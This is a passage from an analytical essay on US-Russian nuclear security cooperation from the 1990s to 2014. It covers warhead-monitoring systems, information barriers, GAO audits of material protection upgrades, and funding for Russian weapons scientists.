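Under WSSX, VNIIA and other Russian institutes and companies developed AMIS, an electronic system for checking that stored warheads are still in their containers and in good condition. Sandia had its own system, the T-1. The two laboratories exchanged equipment, and each tested the other's system. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the tests proved that both worked and did much the same job.

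The next project, TOBOS, brought the Russian system to its intended users. The 12th GUMO, the Russian defence ministry directorate that looks after warheads, offered a research centre near St Petersburg, where specialists tried versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. According to Ding, Russia built its own system with American help, and the two sides shared no code. The Russian military therefore did not have to install American software beside its warheads, which removed the main reason to fear a hidden switch. It could also run the system without showing Americans the readings. After the project ended, the ministry began to use some of the technology at its own facilities.

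The US Defense Department dealt with the same fear differently in a separate project under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which supplied the 12th GUMO with American software for tracking warheads. According to an account by a member of the American side, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Russian storage sites in the mid-1990s faxed their records to headquarters, and the 12th GUMO estimated that a complete audit of its warheads would take two to three weeks. In 1995 the Americans set up a demonstration in Moscow with a dummy database of unclassified historical data. The Russians were interested, but they needed to know that the software had no backdoor through which the West could track their warheads.

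The software came from Oracle, an American company with commercial secrets of its own. After weeks of talks, Oracle agreed to let Russian experts read its code in a secure room at its California headquarters, without electronics, pens or paper. This is a weak check because nobody can memorise such a large program. The Russian defence ministry later reviewed the code itself and x-rayed the hardware. The Americans also paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms so that nobody outside, including themselves, could pick up signals. They financed the command centre in Moscow, but were not allowed in after they confirmed that the builders had finished it.

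The two countries' inventory specialists continued their discussions until 2013 without either side handing over serial numbers, passcodes or dismantlement schedules. The inventory project complicates Ding's view that the Nunn-Lugar programme supplied only external protection. The first delivery to the 12th GUMO, 50 kilometres of fencing, did fit that description. The Russians shipped and installed it themselves so that Americans would not learn about the sites. A database that records every movement, repair and inspection of a warhead is much more central to the system, although it too is outside the weapon.

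### A measurement that gives only yes or no

Some projects required one country to prove something about its own plutonium. The United States was helping to pay for a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, that would hold up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the material came from dismantled weapons. The usual check is to measure the neutrons and gamma rays the plutonium gives off. But these measurements reveal its mass and isotopic composition (the proportions of the different forms of plutonium), and Russia classifies both.

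American laboratories responded with an information barrier, a measuring system that hides its data and gives only an agreed yes-or-no answer. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the version that Russian officials saw at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. The sample, the detectors and the computer were behind the barrier. The system tested six properties, including the age and symmetry of the plutonium, and reported only whether the sample met the agreed standard for each.

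The test for mass shows how this protects a secret. The United States has declassified the fact that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least 500 grams, so the test checked only whether the sample contained more than that. The detectors measured the mass, the computer compared it with the threshold, and a display showed the result. Someone who sees a "yes" learns that the object could be a weapon core, but not whether it contains slightly more than 500 grams or several times as much.

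The system had to assure the plutonium's owner that it would not leak secrets, and assure the inspector that it was not rigged, for example by always displaying "yes". The Americans first measured unclassified plutonium with the data in view, so that the Russian visitors could check that the instruments worked. They then closed the barrier and measured a real weapon component. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the Americans measured it again with the barrier closed to see whether the answers stayed the same. The Americans also showed that the system shut itself down if anyone tried to get past the barrier.

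Another way to identify a warhead is to compare its radiation with a stored "fingerprint" from a warhead known to be genuine. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that this method is generally harder to cheat. But the fingerprint contains secret design information that somebody has to guard between inspections, and inspectors must first be sure that the reference warhead was real. In the 1990s the laboratories shifted most of their effort to yes-or-no tests of separate properties, partly because they could not settle how to protect the fingerprints. These tests, however, cannot tell one type of warhead from another.

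Russia's VNIIEF designed its own information barrier with support from Los Alamos and Livermore, originally for an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That arrangement ended in 2002, before the equipment was finished. The US and Russian governments agreed to complete the equipment under WSSX, and in June 2009 specialists from both countries watched it measure several kilograms of plutonium in Sarov.

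No country has used these systems under a treaty. At Mayak, Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had already converted into unclassified forms. This protected the secret, but inspectors could no longer establish whether the material had come from warheads. The nuclear arms treaties between the two countries could also be verified without the technology, because they counted missiles, bombers and submarines and assigned a number of warheads to each. White said in the round table that the governments had never used the tools for monitoring dismantlement in practice, and that they "remain on the shelf for possible future use".

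*Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) points out that specialists have no agreed measure of how much information a barrier leaks, so they cannot say which of two designs is better. Hidden switches also remain a concern. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) proposes building the detector's electronics around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and storing sensitive data on punched cards. The 6502's designers could not have foreseen this use, so the chip is unlikely to contain a hidden switch.

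Researchers are still producing new schemes, such as the protocol in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) for checking declarations about individual warheads without revealing the underlying data. But there is currently no treaty that could include them. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide from VCDNP, a disarmament studies centre in Vienna, notes that the last such treaty between the two largest nuclear powers has expired without a replacement.

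### How much four cases can show

Ding has only one case in which rivals shared complex technology, and it followed the collapse of a superpower. Russia had both an emergency and years of contact with American scientists, while China and Pakistan had neither to the same degree, so comparing outcomes cannot show which mattered more. Interviews and archives help because they show how people reasoned at the time. Ilkaev, for example, gave a political reason as well as scientific ones: the top leaders of both countries had approved the work, which spared it most of the bureaucracy.

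The warhead database, which is not among Ding's four cases, suggests that good procedures can replace some of the prior contact that Ding considers necessary, though less of it as the work gets closer to deployed weapons. Until direct talks began in April 1995, the 12th GUMO had none of the laboratories' long acquaintance with Americans. It still accepted complicated American software, largely because it could inspect the code and shield the rooms. The first installations came about five years later, so contact still mattered, but the two sides built it up during the project. According to the American account, those years of talks made possible a later extension to storage bunkers at missile bases.

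The technology shared under WSSX may have been only partly complex in Ding's sense. Monitoring equipment and accident response certainly involve tacit knowledge, but most of the work stayed outside the warhead, and the agreement ruled out all classified information. The laboratories protected weapon design information mainly by choosing problems that were only weakly linked to it. The 2000 workshop on dismantlement is the clearest exception, and it took more than seven years to arrange. So the Russian case is better evidence that rivals can pass on tacit knowledge than that they can safely share devices built into a weapon.

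Ding points out that the networks that spread safety knowledge can also leak secrets. On a friendly visit to Lop Nur, Agnew picked up rocks with his hosts' permission and took them home, because American specialists wanted to know how the ground there would transmit the shock of a test. Washington worried more about leaks to China, and the Cox report of 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs. Hecker rejects the common belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft, and argues that cooperation helped make the country a more responsible nuclear power. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes more cautiously from the history of PALs that help with safety must not also advance a rival's capabilities.

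If complex safety knowledge passes through people, it is lost when they are gone. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, David Nokes and Paul White, who helped to create the WSSX agreement, write that some participants have retired and others have died, and that without the agreement younger specialists are not forming the relationships that sensitive discussions require.

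## Security practice passed on, and the evidence that it worked

The work on nuclear material produced fences, seals and databases that outsiders could inspect, while the warhead exchanges produced little they could check. GAO's auditors went to Russia several times to see whether the fences, seals and databases were in place and in use.

### How Soviet controls failed

Soviet nuclear sites watched people closely but kept loose track of material. As a rule, two employees and a member of the security services had to be present when anyone handled nuclear material. Plants kept accounts of their uranium and plutonium, but mainly to check that they were meeting production targets. GAO found that they often estimated amounts they should have measured. For example, some material always sticks in pipes and equipment, and the plants wrote off a standard amount for this without measuring the actual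 loss. A theft smaller than the standard loss might never show up in the books. The man who stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium from Luch in 1992 took about 60 to 75 grams at a time.

The Black Vault's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020), a declassified US document from November 1994, supports Bunn's point that Soviet security was directed against outsiders. By the mid-1990s the danger also came from inside. An official at one large weapons site told GAO that months without pay had made its own workers a greater risk. The surrounding city was also letting in businesspeople and outside workers the site knew nothing about. The official said that nobody had stolen nuclear material there, but that platinum and gold had gone missing.

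In March 1995, GAO's auditors visited the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow, and found the concrete fence around the main facility crumbling. Escorted by an institute official, they showed no identification when they entered a site that held several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material. The only guard in the building was unarmed. At a reactor institute in Obninsk, staff were still counting their small disks of uranium and plutonium, which numbered between 70,000 and 80,000. Many sites sealed their containers with wire and wax, which a thief could remove and replace without anyone noticing. Staff had to go through hundreds of paper records to find out whether something was missing, while American facilities could update their accounts within a day, and some within four hours.

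### One container at a modernised site

MPC&A has three parts. Protection keeps intruders out and stops anyone from carrying material away. Control establishes who is responsible for each item and shows whether somebody has tampered with it. Accounting records how much material there is and where.

When a container of plutonium arrives at a modernised store, staff first measure its radiation to determine what material it holds and how much. They enter the result in a computer and give the container a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal. A named custodian becomes responsible for it, and from then on two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles it.

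The container then goes into a vault. At Mayak, which produced plutonium for Russian weapons, the vault is a set of trenches under interlocking concrete blocks that weigh a ton each. GAO reported in 2001 that these blocks covered more than 5,000 containers and over 15 tonnes of plutonium. A thief would need time to move the blocks, and meanwhile sensors and cameras should alert the guards. At the exit, people and vehicles pass a portal monitor, which detects radiation from hidden nuclear material.

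Staff can later take an inventory by scanning the bar codes and checking the seals, without opening anything. Accounting is harder in a workshop, where people cut, melt or dissolve the material. Suppose a workshop starts the month with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and sends out 15. It should have 105 left. If staff find 104.9, they must decide whether the missing 100 grams is a measurement error or theft. One month's figure may not settle this, but a similar shortfall month after month suggests that somebody is stealing.

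A site needs both physical barriers and accounting for its nuclear material, because concrete blocks do little against an employee with a valid badge and accounting will not stop an armed gang. The Energy Department's 1998 guidelines also called for barriers close to the material, because a thief may find a way around a distant fence. The Russian systems were less strict than American ones. They were meant to stop individual employees and small groups of criminals, which let the department cover more material with its budget.

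### From a demonstration to a national programme

Under the contracts of June 1994, VNIIEF began with a model system in Sarov rather than opening its plutonium stores, and demonstrated it in March 1995. The system combined Russian and American equipment and included computerised accounts, instruments for measuring material inside containers, a monitored store and a way to search for lost items. According to GAO, the demonstration had no immediate effect on the protection of real material, but it made other Russian defence sites more interested in joining.

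Staff at the Kurchatov Institute began designing an automated accounting system with a private American research institute in September 1993, according to a Russian account published by the National Academies. The laboratory programme then modernised one of Kurchatov's reactor sites, which held about 80 kilograms of weapons-usable material, by adding a new fence, better lighting, cameras, a portal monitor and computerised accounts. The protective equipment at Kurchatov was mostly Russian-made, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. Designers at other sites later chose Russian equipment because it was easier to repair and to find parts for.

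The American laboratories paid for specified products only after checking them against the contract. This let them start wherever a Russian site was willing. Snezhinsk began receiving portal monitors in June 1995 because its own officials were worried about who could enter a key site. Obninsk finished a first phase that September, and Tomsk-7, a large plant in Siberia, signed up for monitors at all its exits.

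The government-to-government programme moved more slowly. In March 1994 American officials proposed to start at two plants that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. The Russian atomic ministry refused and allowed work only on a production line for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. The ministry was also quarrelling with Russia's new nuclear regulator over who was in charge. By the end of the 1995 financial year, the programme had committed $59.2 million to projects in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus but had spent only $3.8 million. It had completed no projects by January 1996. The laboratories had spent $14.3 million of $17.1 million and had improved controls at five Russian facilities.

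Defense Department officials objected to how GAO compared the success of the two programmes, which they considered complementary. They had a point, because the government programme was also helping four countries write regulations and set up national tracking systems, which a contract between two laboratories could not do. The government programme's spending figures were also too low, since GAO had found earlier that work on Nunn-Lugar projects was worth almost double the reported spending. But even twice the reported $3.8 million is only about half of what the laboratories spent.

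The Energy Department was already carrying out both programmes, although the Defense Department paid for one of them. In September 1995 President Clinton told the Energy Department to plan for better controls by 2002 at every site in the former Soviet Union that held weapons-usable material. He also made the department responsible for funding and managing the government programme from the 1996 financial year. The department's own contribution rose from about $10 million in 1995 to $85 million in 1996, according to *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011), a study based on documents and interviews with officials.

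The department first expected to need $400 million over seven years. By 2001 it estimated $2.2 billion, with the last payments in 2020. Russia's economy had collapsed in 1998, so sites would need help with running costs for much longer. The sites also had three times as many buildings as the department had assumed. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations* explains that American specialists kept finding more as they gained access to more of the Russian complex.

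*The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* argues that the work went best when officials set goals and found money while scientists planned and supervised the projects. It attributes the slowdown of the late 1990s mainly to growing bureaucratic control in both countries. But the work had also become harder, because the first projects were at sites that wanted help, and many of the remaining buildings were among the most secret in Russia.

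### Equipment installed

In February 2001 GAO counted 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material at risk of theft in Russia, in 252 buildings. New security systems covered 192 tonnes, at a cost of about $601 million. Only 86 of those tonnes had complete systems, while the other 106 had what the Energy Department called rapid upgrades, such as bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a rule that two people be present.

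Most of the progress was outside the weapons complex. The department had completed its work in 51 of 89 civilian buildings and 21 of 36 naval ones, but in only 9 of 127 buildings at weapons sites. Russia did not let the American teams into 93 of those 127. At Sarov, the Americans had given staff equipment to install in buildings that the Americans could not enter, and a review team from the US laboratories judged that the risk of theft there was still high. The friendships described earlier helped to start the programme, but even where they were strongest, they did not get the Americans into the most sensitive buildings.

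The Russian navy was more forthcoming. It was short of money, and its commanders feared that delaying protection could cost far more than providing it, according to another account published by the National Academies. With American help, it moved tens of tonnes of reactor fuel from poorly guarded places to two new storage complexes near Murmansk and Vladivostok. By late 2006, the US Energy and Defense Departments had also spent about $920 million on improving security at 62 warhead sites and making transport safer.

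At that point the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on nuclear material in Russia and other countries, and said it had "secured" 175 buildings with about 300 tonnes. GAO called this figure potentially misleading because work on 51 of the buildings was unfinished. These buildings still lacked equipment from the later phase of the work, which included most of the measures against theft by employees. The department considered such theft the greatest danger. The programme also did not cover two plants that assembled and dismantled warheads and held hundreds of tonnes of material. Russia turned down even offers of help that did not require Americans to visit. It also kept major facilities in three closed cities out of the programme.

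When Russia ended most of the cooperation in December 2014, the Americans had completed many projects at the 25 sites where they were working. GAO could not say how many in its 2020 review because the Energy Department did not have a full list. American specialists estimated that one site was 90 per cent finished. At another, several kilometres of fencing with guard towers and sensors were still incomplete.

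### Practice adopted

GAO's auditors visited nine Russian sites for the 2001 report. They saw plenty of equipment working as intended, but at three sites equipment was not being used properly. At one, the gate of the central store had been left open and unattended so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, the guards did nothing when the auditors set off the metal detectors, and the portal monitors were out of order. At the third, the material was kept in old containers that gave less protection, while heavy new ones stood empty.

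*Renewing the Partnership* (2000), from the Russian American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, found much less progress in nuclear material accounting than in physical protection. A contractor can build a fence and leave, but accounts are accurate only if employees measure and record every movement of the material. Accurate accounts also require a reliable starting figure, which many Soviet sites never had. By early 2001, only a fifth of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to a new national database.

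The Americans therefore spent part of their budget on people. They supported two training centres for site staff and a two-year graduate degree at a Moscow university. They also helped write regulations and trained the inspectors who would enforce them.

American funding may have unintentionally encouraged some sites to keep their uranium. The Energy Department wanted to move material into fewer buildings and convert some of the highly enriched uranium into a form useless for weapons. Officials at Luch, which did some of this conversion, told GAO that they had trouble getting uranium from other sites, which believed they would receive more American money if they kept it. Employees who worked with such material also received higher pay, longer holidays and early retirement. By the end of 2000, the program had converted about 1.6 tonnes but had not emptied any buildings.

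### Practice kept up

The Americans finished their work at one facility in 1998, and Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and fixing it cost about $800,000. The Energy Department was partly to blame because it had made no specific plan for maintenance.

Congress had by then ordered the department to prepare Russia to run the systems alone by 2013. In September 2006 the deputy head of Rosatom, the agency that had replaced the atomic ministry, said Russia no longer needed American help. But officials at three of the four institutes GAO visited for its 2007 report doubted that they could afford the upkeep. Some American equipment also lacked Russian certification, so the Russian government might refuse to pay for its maintenance.

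The department began to rate each site on whether it could keep its system going, for example whether it trained its own staff, budgeted for repairs and tested its equipment. GAO expected in 2010 that Russia would miss the 2013 deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, most of them from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and low ratings fell by about half. But many sites still scored low in some areas, and in their closing reports the teams raised concerns about funding, guard response and security culture, meaning the priority that managers and staff give to security in their daily work.

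Little is known about what happened after the American money stopped. GAO reported in 2020 that hardly any Americans had visited the sites since 2014. Russia had improved its regulations, some with continued American technical advice, but nobody outside could tell how well the sites complied. The people GAO interviewed disagreed on whether Russia was spending enough. Independent experts thought the sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were probably not doing enough about theft by their own employees.

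### Did the programmes prevent a disaster?

Hecker writes in his epilogue that "none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came to pass". He argues that no one stole or sold a nuclear weapon and that the loss of nuclear material was minimal.

The claim about weapons is stronger because warheads had serial numbers, so somebody would probably have noticed if one was missing. The claim about material is much harder to prove. In March 1994, after the Luch theft, police in St Petersburg arrested three men who were trying to sell 3.05 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to Russian press reports, someone had smuggled it out of a plant near Moscow in an oversized glove. That August, German officials seized 560 grams of mixed uranium and plutonium from a Moscow flight at Munich airport, and in December Prague police found 2.72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In early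 2007, the press reported that Georgia had caught a Russian citizen with about 100 grams more.

The highly enriched uranium in these cases adds up to about 7.4 kilograms, less than a third of what the International Atomic Energy Agency thinks a bomb requires, which supports Hecker. But these are only the cases that came to light, and a country that never made a complete count cannot know how much it has lost. GAO's cases also don't show that theft declined once the new systems were in place, because GAO drew up its main list in 1996, when the work had barely begun.

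The sites that stayed closed to Americans offer a rough comparison. They held hundreds of tonnes of material, and if Hecker is right that there was no disaster anywhere, there was none at those sites either. American equipment therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Russian guards, the loyalty of the staff and the recovery of the Russian economy must be part of it. The comparison is not a fair test, however, because the closed sites included some of the most heavily guarded in Russia. The thefts that GAO could link to a particular place came from Luch, in Podolsk, and reportedly from the plant near Moscow. The American programme did most of its early work at less secretive sites like these.

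Roth judges that without the cooperation the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher today. This is plausible, because the equipment the Americans found in 2002 showed that at least one site did not maintain modern security on its own. It is reasonable to conclude that the programmes made theft harder at dozens of sites in the years when Russia could least afford to do this itself. Nobody can show whether they stopped a particular theft, let alone a bomb.

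Participants' praise for the programmes should be read with the same caution as their accounts of trust. Bunn, who advised the White House on the early cooperation, writes that the scientists worked together "to save the world", and admits to overstating slightly. Participants are more convincing when they criticise their own side. Vladimir Yuferev of VNIIEF, for example, wrote that Russia's security culture and accounting still needed strengthening, and expected funding to fall once the cooperation ended.

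GAO had no stake in the programmes, but it also relied on people who did. In 2001 it used the judgements of a review team of American laboratory staff, who worked mainly from documents and generally did not visit the sites. Russian managers who told the auditors they could not cope without American money had an obvious reason to say so. For the 2007 report, Rosatom refused to let GAO into any facility it controlled, and for the 2020 report, the Russian government declined all interview requests.

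## Reciprocity and funding

Rosatom refused to let GAO into its facilities for the 2007 report, although the United States had been paying to secure Russian nuclear material for more than a decade. The two governments had never settled what that money entitled the Americans to see or how much say it gave them.

In a reciprocal arrangement, each side gives and receives access, knowledge or effort that it values. The arrangement can be equal in three separate ways. Access is equal when each side sees about as much of the other's sites, staff and data. Benefit is equal when both gain about as much, even if they gain different things. Standing is equal when both have the same say in their joint work, whoever pays for it.

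### Equal in one way and not in another

In the summer of 1994 Nikolai Yegorov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, took a Russian team to the Hanford site in Washington State to see how the Americans guarded their plutonium. An American team then visited the plutonium store at Mayak. Access was equal, since each side had seen one of the other's stores, but the Americans wanted to help improve Russian security and no Russian help was proposed for Hanford. Matthew Bunn describes these visits in a chapter of *End of an Era*, edited by Bidgood and Potter (2021), and adds that Russian experts eventually visited nearly all the major facilities of the American weapons complex.

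The joint physics experiments came closer to benefiting both sides equally, since both laboratories wanted the results and neither could have got them alone. A country could also benefit without getting access. Both countries wanted better security at the Russian plants that assembled and dismantled warheads, and in the mid-1990s the United States began paying for it even though no American could go inside.

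In the early lab-to-lab work on nuclear material, American and Russian specialists worked as equals even though most of the money was American. They planned projects together and used each other's ideas. This equality depended on American restraint, because the United States could use its funding to insist on its own way at any time, and it began to do so in 1997.

### Who paid for what

The American laboratories began the cooperation with their directors' discretionary funds, according to *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation*. Annual spending on nuclear material security then rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997. The Defense Department contributed $30.6 million in 1995 and $14.3 million in 1996, after which the Energy Department paid for all of it.

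This was a small part of a much larger effort, which also covered missiles and chemical weapons. Kenneth Luongo, who had led the Energy Department's task force on nuclear material, estimated that the whole effort cost about $1 billion a year a decade after it began. In 2002 the Group of Eight industrial countries promised more, with $10 billion from the United States over ten years and another $10 billion from the other members. Russia said it would contribute about $2 billion. The National Academies' *Tools for Overcoming Impediments to Cooperation*, from a joint workshop with Russian experts, welcomed Russia's pledge as the start of its transition from recipient to partner.

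To win political support, the sponsors of the Nunn-Lugar law required the administration to certify that recipients met a list of conditions before it could spend anything in the former Soviet states. President George W. Bush later declined to certify that Russia met them, which held up funding for a long time. A dispute about one kind of weapon could also interrupt work on another. According to the Carnegie Endowment, work under Nunn-Lugar almost stopped twice in 2002 because of a disagreement over what Russia had declared about its chemical and biological weapons.

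It also mattered which Russian organisation received the money. For the navy's nuclear fuel, the Americans paid the Kurchatov Institute, which ran the project as the main contractor. Its staff had Russian security clearances and had worked with the navy for years. Because the contracts went through their institute, they had good reason to get Russian officials to approve the project, and they knew how to do it in ways no American could have.

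### Paying weapons scientists for civilian work

Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. The United States supported three programs to keep weapons scientists from selling their knowledge abroad. The State Department contributed to the International Science and Technology Center, the grant-giving body that VNIIEF's leaders had at first wanted to avoid. The Energy Department started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 and had spent about $309 million on it by 2007. It also ran the Nuclear Cities Initiative from 1998 to 2006 to create jobs in the closed cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex.

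Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention at first funded direct projects between American laboratories and former Soviet institutes. Later it also required an American company to join and match the department's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment. The partners worked on products such as needle-free injectors and a cheap artificial leg. No agreement between governments exempted the payments from tax, so the department sent them through three tax-exempt organisations, which paid the money into the scientists' personal bank accounts. Up to seven offices and organisations handled a payment. Scientists at 9 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed in 2007 said they had waited three months to a year for their money.

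GAO's main concern was who received the money. The auditors selected 207 of the scheme's 929 projects and compiled complete payment records for 97, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472, or 54 per cent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's own guidance required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have such experience from the Soviet era, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

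The department often could not tell whom it was paying. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' CVs, and three American laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds. One project to look for useful biological compounds listed 27 people in its proposal but eventually paid 152. GAO found no sign in the files that anyone had checked the additional names.

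The department's figures for new jobs were also unreliable. It reported that the scheme had helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but almost a third were part-time, and nobody independently checked the numbers that companies and institutes supplied. One Russian institute had supposedly reported 350 jobs, but its officials told GAO that no more than 160 people there worked on the commercial projects, most of them part-time.

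The Energy Department disputed much of this. It said that financial information on all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. It gave limited weight to what scientists said about their own past, and preferred the judgement of American laboratory staff who knew the institutes. It also pointed out that no rule excluded young scientists, whom some projects needed in order to succeed. It said it had since confirmed its original jobs figures.

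GAO doubted that the department could have analysed all its payment records in the time it took to comment on a draft report. But the auditors had not picked projects at random, so the 54 per cent figure may not hold for the whole scheme. Some scientists may also have kept quiet about secret work. American officials gave this explanation for a project in which an earlier audit had found that 90 per cent of participants had no weapons experience, but GAO found that nothing had prevented those scientists from declaring such work.

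Bellona (2008) reported that John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, asked whether the scheme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Some of the institutes involved also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building in Iran. According to Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, this led some lawmakers to ask whether American money was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

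Whether paying younger scientists was a mistake depends partly on who was likely to leave. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working in a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. About a fifth said they would. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Deborah Ball, gives more detail. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Twelve per cent of those with grants were willing to go, compared with 25 per cent of those without. Older scientists were less willing than younger ones, and experience of weapons research made no difference. A young scientist with no weapons background was therefore at least as likely to consider leaving as an old bomb designer, but had much less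 weapons knowledge to offer.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference between the two groups supports this, but scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been better disposed towards the West. The result probably does not just reflect the fact that successful scientists win grants, because people with Western grants were also less willing to go than people with only Russian ones. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey, which was evaluating the programme's own grants. The survey left out the weapons designers in Sarov and Snezhinsk because the atomic ministry refused access to its institutes. Saying that one would consider a job abroad is also very different from taking one, and the feared exodus never happened.

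The evidence that grants helped scientists through the bad years is stronger than the evidence that they gave them new careers. Many institute officials told GAO that the Energy Department's money had been particularly useful in the late 1990s, but the Carnegie Endowment judged that American efforts to redirect weapons scientists were not producing new and lasting jobs. The State Department had a way to end its support, which was to "graduate" institutes that could pay regular salaries and attract other funding. It considered the Kurchatov Institute ready to graduate in fiscal year 2003. The Energy Department had no such criteria and went on to fund six new projects at Kurchatov and a related company.

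### Why one-sided funding can make cooperation fragile

A government that pays for work abroad has to show its legislature where the money went, so it demands access and audits. The recipient government sees this as foreigners looking into its secrets and treating it as a charity case. Once it can fund the work itself, it has much less reason to accept these conditions.

Much of the Russian record fits this argument. Bunn writes in Bidgood and Potter that the cooperation left a "sour taste" for many Russians, especially those who had not taken part. It presented Russia as a weak country that could not look after its own nuclear material, and it let Americans into places that had been closed to all foreigners. In July 2007 a senior Russian atomic official told GAO that Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists were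 not a proliferation risk. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they were paying salaries regularly and staff were unlikely to leave for countries of concern. Many were still glad of the American money, which helped them keep people who might otherwise move to the United States or Western Europe. The central government therefore had less to gain from the program than the institutes did.

GAO recommended that if the Energy Department decided to continue the program, it should ask Russia to share the cost of future projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

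But the United States also paid for most of the work between 1994 and 1997, when cooperation on nuclear material was growing fastest, so one-sided funding alone cannot have spoiled it. The disputes over access suggest that the way American officials used their power as funders mattered more.

### What the Americans could see

The problem of access "plagued the programs from their inception", according to the National Academies' *Political Challenges to Cooperation on Nonproliferation*, a study by American and Russian experts. It was hard to avoid because a 1993 Russian law made the security arrangements at nuclear weapons facilities a state secret, including the alarms that Americans had paid for and wanted to check.

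The laboratories had worked around this at the most sensitive sites by accepting photographs and records of how the Russians used the equipment as proof that it was in place. Charles Curtis, the under-secretary of energy, was prepared to defend this arrangement in Congress by arguing that preventing nuclear terrorism was more urgent than tracking every dollar.

In 1997, Energy Department headquarters took control of the work from the laboratories. There was a case for more coordination, since experts from three American laboratories had recommended four different computerised accounting systems to a single Russian site. But headquarters wrote new standards without consulting the Russians or letting them read the result. American team leaders then had to tell their Russian partners that some improvements they had already agreed on were no longer acceptable.

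The department also refused to pay for any project that Americans could not visit. Work at the warhead assembly plants stopped and never resumed. Bunn, who had left the government by then, considers this a betrayal of the Russian specialists who had assured their security services that the Americans would be reliable partners.

The Defense Department had similar trouble with warhead storage sites. In April 1997 it agreed with the Russian military on a "quick fix" for 50 sites and delivered miles of fencing and hundreds of sensors. Much of this equipment was still in warehouses years later because the two sides could not agree on access.

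Byron Gardner of Sandia, who led the American team working with the Russian navy, helped break the deadlock. In September 1998 he met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and suggested that they improve security for the navy's nuclear weapons and confirm the work in a way that would not reveal too many secrets. Nobody in Washington had authorised the offer. Yurasov thought the idea too sensitive to discuss by telephone or email and promised a one-word answer. Soon afterwards Gardner received an email that said "da", and he had to explain to the Energy Department what he had proposed.

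The Defense Department later reached its own compromise. The two sides locked a camera in a box under joint seal, some distance from the storage site. During an audit they opened the box and gave the camera to a Russian officer, who photographed the fencing and other equipment for the Americans to examine. When the Americans needed proof of something inside a closed building, they often gave the Russians a unique object to include in the picture, so nobody could pass off an old photograph as new.

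American officials had reasons to want more than photographs. They worried that someone might divert the money, or that it was in effect subsidising Russia's nuclear industry. A photograph can show a lock on a gate but not whether staff use it, and GAO's auditors had discovered an open gate at one store only by going there. Visits also exposed mistakes in the schemes for scientists. An American laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project was supporting people from the Soviet biological weapons programme. When GAO visited the institute in July 2007, the project leader said neither he nor the institute had ever done such work. The department cancelled the project the same month.

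So the demand for direct access made sense where Russia was willing to grant it. But at the warhead assembly plants, which Russian officials had always said would be closed to Americans, the demand produced neither access nor better security.

### Rejected proposals and unkept promises

Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who worked on the joint experiments with VNIIEF, thought the United States had neglected joint science, which the Russians valued most. The leaders of the Russian weapons complex had always strongly favoured it, and they also oversaw Russia's part in the government programmes. Lindemuth argued in 2009 that the United States could have made them reluctant to help with the programmes it cared about by rejecting their scientific proposals and failing to keep promises to expand the joint work.

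Specialists from the three American laboratories, VNIIEF and VNIITF held five computing workshops between 1992 and 1997, which Lindemuth considered highly successful. The head of the Energy Department's computing programme then ruled that his office's money could not fund any more. The Russians could not understand why, since computing was one of the three broad subjects the two governments had approved under the Moscow Protocol. A few workshops would have cost very little compared with the $100 million a year the department was spending on the security of nuclear material.

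To show how senior the Russians involved were, Lindemuth also cited letters sent to the Energy Department between May and August 1995 by a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the scientific leaders of VNIIEF and finally the minister, Viktor Mikhailov.

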